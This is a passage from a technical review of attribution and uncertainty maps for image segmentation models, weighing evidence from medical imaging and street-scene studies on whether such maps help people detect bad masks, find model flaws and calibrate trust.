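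LISA-7B's average score on requests that describe an object directly was 0.31 for the original photographs and 0.73 for the edited ones. Eight of the nine models that Li and colleagues tested also did worse on the edited photographs. The researchers conclude that the models rely on what the context leads them to expect. This is plausible, since the surroundings originally contained a bus, but traces of the bus that survived the editing could have had the same effect.

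They also trained a model, RobustSeg, on such pairs of images. The best earlier model on this measure scored 0.20 on the original photographs and 0.43 on the edited ones, and RobustSeg reduced these scores to 0.11 and 0.40. The training therefore helped mainly with requests for objects that had never been in the scene, and much less with the errors that might come from context.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) found that SAM 3 did worse than an image classifier with standard training when backgrounds were misleading. The backgrounds may not have been the only reason, because the task was to name the object rather than outline it, and SAM 3 had not been trained for that task.

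These studies of newer models compare outputs. To make attribution maps for SAM 3, a user would first have to choose a suitable target to explain. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (November 2026) found that SAM 3 can locate camouflaged objects internally but then suppresses them, because a separate presence score indicates that the requested concept is absent. A map of the mask's logits would show what helped SAM 3 locate the object. To learn why it returned no mask, or why it accepted "polar bear", a user would have to explain the presence score instead.

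## Do the maps help people judge a segmentation?

People may use an attribution map to judge whether a particular mask is wrong, whether the model has a flaw that affects many masks, or whether to act on a result or redo it by hand. A map could help with one of these judgments and be useless for another. For example, it could help a developer find a shortcut the model has learned without giving a surgeon any reason to trust the outline of a tumour.

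### Spotting a bad mask

A hospital that runs a model on a new scan has no correct mask to compare the result with. Hasany and colleagues tested whether their MiSuRe maps, which show a small part of the image that is enough to reproduce the model's mask, could help to identify bad masks. They took three numbers from each map:

- d, the number of times the method had to expand the visible area before the model reproduced its mask
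- q, the Dice overlap between the original mask and the one the model produced from the final region
- r, the size of the final region divided by the size of the predicted organ

They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

P(good mask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁d + w₂q + w₃r)))

A mask counted as good if its Dice overlap with the correct mask was above 0.9. The results for slices of abdominal CT scans include the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random good mask gets a higher probability than a random bad one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

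| Organ | Slices | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left kidney | 242 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Right kidney | 260 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Gallbladder | 147 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Liver | 422 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Spleen | 255 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Stomach | 292 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Aorta | 540 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Pancreas | 217 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

The pancreas has the highest accuracy but the lowest AUC. This can happen when nearly all the masks are on the same side of the 0.9 threshold, because a classifier that gives every mask the same label is then almost always right.

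The high AUCs for the kidneys are promising, but Hasany and colleagues don't describe a separate test set. Neighbouring slices from one patient look alike, so a fair test would use patients left out of training. The classifier may also be relying partly on organ size. In these scans, smaller predicted organs generally needed more expansions and relatively larger regions, and small masks tend to have lower Dice scores. Comparing it with a classifier that used only the mask's area would show how much the maps add.

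A simpler alternative is an uncertainty map, which shows where the model's output is uncertain rather than which parts of the image influenced that output. One common measure of uncertainty is entropy, whose formula Achara and colleagues also use to score label flips. With base-2 logarithms, a pixel's entropy is 1 when object and background are equally likely and about 0.08 when one of them has a probability of 0.99.

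Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, used entropy to flag bad masks in MRI scans of 50 patients from two hospitals that supplied no training data. They ran five networks 30 times each, randomly switching off parts of each network, and computed the entropy from all 150 predictions. They flagged a mask if its average entropy was above a threshold chosen on other patients. They defined a bad mask as one with a Dice score below 0.80 and report a sensitivity of 84.3% and a specificity of 79.6%. The confidence intervals correspond to catching 16 of 19 bad masks and wrongly flagging 6 of 31 acceptable ones. With only 19 bad masks, the true sensitivity could be between about 62% and 95%.

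Another option is to check whether several networks draw the same mask. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, compared ways of detecting failures on five public collections of 3D scans, including scans that differed from the training data. The most consistent method was the average Dice overlap between the masks of K networks:

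agreement = [2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ_(a<b) Dice(y_a, y_b)

Here y_a is the mask from network a. If three networks overlap pairwise by 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the agreement is 0.90. Zenk and colleagues also note that an image's average uncertainty depends on the object's size, so uncertainty maps can have the same weakness as MiSuRe's features.

No study seems to have compared MiSuRe's features with uncertainty on the same masks. The published figures can't show which is better, because the organs, scans and definitions of a bad mask differ. For such a comparison, Zenk and colleagues recommend measuring the average error of the masks a user would accept. Suppose four masks have errors of 0.10, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.72. Swapping the first two in the ranking lowers the rank correlation as much as swapping the last two. But for a user who accepts only the top-ranked mask, only the first swap changes the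 error, raising it from 0.10 to 0.50.

For now, uncertainty or agreement between networks is the better default for flagging bad masks, because the evidence for these methods comes from new patients. Basic entropy also needs no extra model runs, whereas MiSuRe needs about 100. Attribution might still help when a wrong mask has low uncertainty. If several networks learned the same shortcut from the same training images, they could agree on a bad mask, and only checking the evidence they used would reveal the problem.

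### Finding a flaw in the model or the data

Attribution maps have a better record at exposing flaws, although the controlled evidence comes from classification and related tasks such as object detection. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps. Of the 47 that included a comparison without explanations, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. The percentages total more than 100% because a study could report several outcomes.

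Attribution maps helped most consistently when people were looking for bugs or biases. For example, maps made participants more likely to report that a classifier relied on a biased cue. The maps did not help people understand why a classifier confused two similar species of fox, which suggests that they might also help only a little in explaining why a model confuses road with sidewalk.

The maps help much less in finding flaws that nobody suspects, as the experiments with planted shortcuts showed. Müller also describes interviews in which professional developers found an apparent problem in a few examples and then stopped looking for others.

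For segmentation, the evidence consists mainly of individual observations. *SegNBDT* (2020), which builds a decision tree into a street-scene model, found that the model noticeably highlighted the road when classifying something as sidewalk. This gives a developer something to test, but it isn't necessarily a flaw, because being beside a road can be valid evidence that something is a sidewalk.

Maps can also suggest changes to the data. *Explainable hybrid vision transformers and convolutional network for multimodal glioma segmentation* (2024) gave a brain tumour model one of its four types of MRI image at a time and made Grad-CAM maps. T1 images seemed to contribute very little, so the paper suggests that developers could leave them out without losing accuracy. But a network trained on four types may behave unusually when it receives only one, so retraining it without T1 would be a better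 test.

### What expert reviews can show

Papers often claim that heatmaps help clinicians but don't test this with clinicians. *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model*, from November 2026, says separate heatmaps for each tumour class let healthcare professionals verify the segmentation. *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders* (2025) found very few papers that included feedback from medical experts. Another review, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), states its main finding in its title.

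One exception, the glioma study, interviewed two neurosurgeons with ten and seven years of experience. They considered Grad-CAM valuable for understanding the model's decisions. However, they did not judge any masks without the maps, so the interviews can't show whether the maps improved their judgement.

In *KneeXNet-2.5D*, Sanogo, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked two orthopaedic surgeons to review 15 knee MRI scans with entropy maps and the model's masks of the cartilage and meniscus. The surgeons judged whether the masks were anatomically accurate and whether the uncertain areas matched ambiguous anatomy, such as the edges of the cartilage. Both said that the masks were consistent with the anatomy and that the uncertain areas often matched places where clinicians might disagree.

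A review like this can catch gross errors and show whether experts find the display understandable, but it is weak evidence that the map is useful. Segmentation models are usually least certain at the edges of objects, where people also tend to disagree, so the surgeons would probably have approved the uncertainty maps of many other models. The review also did not test whether the maps helped the surgeons find errors they would otherwise have missed.

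Sanogo and colleagues also report a "faithfulness" test, in which adding noise to the 20% of pixels with the highest entropy lowered the mean Dice score from 0.88 to 0.26. They chose pixels where the output was uncertain, not pixels that an attribution method had ranked as important, so this is not a deletion test of an attribution map. The output can be uncertain at a pixel because the evidence there is weak, while the model relies on clearer tissue nearby.

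The fall in Dice is also hard to interpret without a control. Cartilage is thin, so the most uncertain 20% of pixels may have covered much of it, and noise there would corrupt the image of the tissue the model had to segment. Adding the same noise to an equal number of confidently labelled cartilage pixels would show whether the uncertain ones mattered more. Sanogo and colleagues say future work should include clinical trials with users and could add attribution maps.

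### Deciding whether to rely on a mask

There do not seem to be any controlled studies of whether attribution maps help people decide when to rely on a segmentation. The closest experiments with segmentation used uncertainty maps.

In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025), four experienced oncologists corrected masks of the prostate and rectum for 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same original masks again, this time with a map of how much ten networks disagreed at each voxel. The three whose times were measured worked 14 to 33% faster with the map. For the prostate, the oncologists also edited 50% fewer voxels in the areas of lowest uncertainty, but there was no clear pattern for the rectum.

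The change in editing suggests that the oncologists relied more on the model where it appeared certain. The study can't show whether they were right to do so, because it did not compare their corrections with an independent reference. They always saw the uncertainty map in the second round, so practice may explain some of the time saved. The masks were good to begin with, which left few serious errors to catch.

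One oncologist said the map was not helpful, but their ratings changed the most when it was available. People's opinions of a map may therefore be a poor guide to how it affects them. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that researchers should distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour.

Duan and colleagues also tested their uncertainty maps on nine physicians, who each judged 30 masks, half of them with a map. The maps raised the average trust rating from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and reduced the review time from 45 to 39 seconds. The researchers present the higher trust as a benefit, but they had chosen equal numbers of masks with high, medium and low Dice scores, and a useful map should lower trust in the worst ones. They don't report trust separately for good and bad masks, so the average could have risen partly because physicians trusted bad masks more.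 The maps did highlight the errors in four of the five worst masks, but they don't say whether the physicians rejected those masks.

Experiments on classification support this concern. Müller found that attribution maps can make people agree with a model more often without making them more accurate. In one study, the maps led medical experts to see disease in normal images. In another, people agreed more with a model's uncertain predictions and less with its confident ones.

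Clinicians don't accept every map. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which did not involve segmentation, expert radiographers disagreed with the heatmap 45.8% of the time. The heatmaps could still be correct if the model used evidence that the radiographers would not. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024) reviewed seven medical imaging studies. Explanations were associated with greater trust in four, had little or no effect in two, and gave unclear results in one. These results don't show whether the trust was justified.

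There is even less evidence outside medicine, where the decisions also differ. A driver-assistance engineer usually decides whether to release a model, not whether to accept one mask. Attribution maps could help by revealing a recurring flaw, if the engineer confirms it by changing the images. An analyst making maps from thousands of satellite images first needs to know which ones to check. An uncertainty score can rank them, while attribution maps would add thousands more images to interpret.

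### Measuring misplaced trust

Suppose a model mistakes a fold of the colon for a polyp. If the user applies Seg-Grad-CAM to the layer just before a final one-by-one convolution, the map is a rescaled copy of the model's scores and will highlight the fold. A doctor who sees that the map agrees with the mask may take it as a second piece of evidence, even though both come from the same scores.

To measure this effect, researchers could randomly assign clinicians to four groups. All groups would judge the same masks, but with different displays:

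1. The mask alone.
2. The mask and an uncertainty map.
3. The mask and an attribution map that has done well in deletion and insertion tests.
4. The mask and an equally convincing map that has failed those tests, such as a blurred copy of the predicted mask.

Other clinicians would first rate the plausibility of the attribution maps, so that the researchers could match the last two groups for it. Colours and transparency should also match, since display choices may affect people's judgement, a question that *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) investigates. Using separate groups avoids practice effects. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) notes that this design eliminates order effects but prevents participants from comparing the displays.

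The clinicians would accept, correct or reject each mask, and rate their trust separately. The masks should include errors the model makes with high confidence, because uncertainty maps are likely to miss those.

The analysis must separate good masks from bad ones. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) defines justified positive trust as the percentage of a model's correct predictions that people expect to be correct, and justified negative trust as the percentage of its wrong predictions that they expect to be wrong. For segmentation, researchers could count the good masks that clinicians accept and the bad masks that they don't. Here is an invented result for 60 good masks and 40 bad ones:

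| | Mask alone | Mask and unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| Good masks accepted | 48 (80%) | 54 (90%) |
| Bad masks corrected or rejected | 24 (60%) | 16 (40%) |
| All masks accepted | 64 | 78 |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 70 |

With the map, clinicians accept more masks, including eight more bad ones, and make fewer correct decisions overall. The map would still look successful in a study that measured only acceptance or average trust. If the faithful map led to the same result, its faithfulness would not have helped the clinicians, but if they accepted fewer bad masks with it than with the unfaithful map, that would be evidence that faithfulness matters to users.

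The same approach would work for engineers. They could examine maps from two models, one of which relies on parked cars to find sidewalks, and decide which to release. Researchers would record how often the engineers chose the sound model and whether they could identify the flaw in the other.
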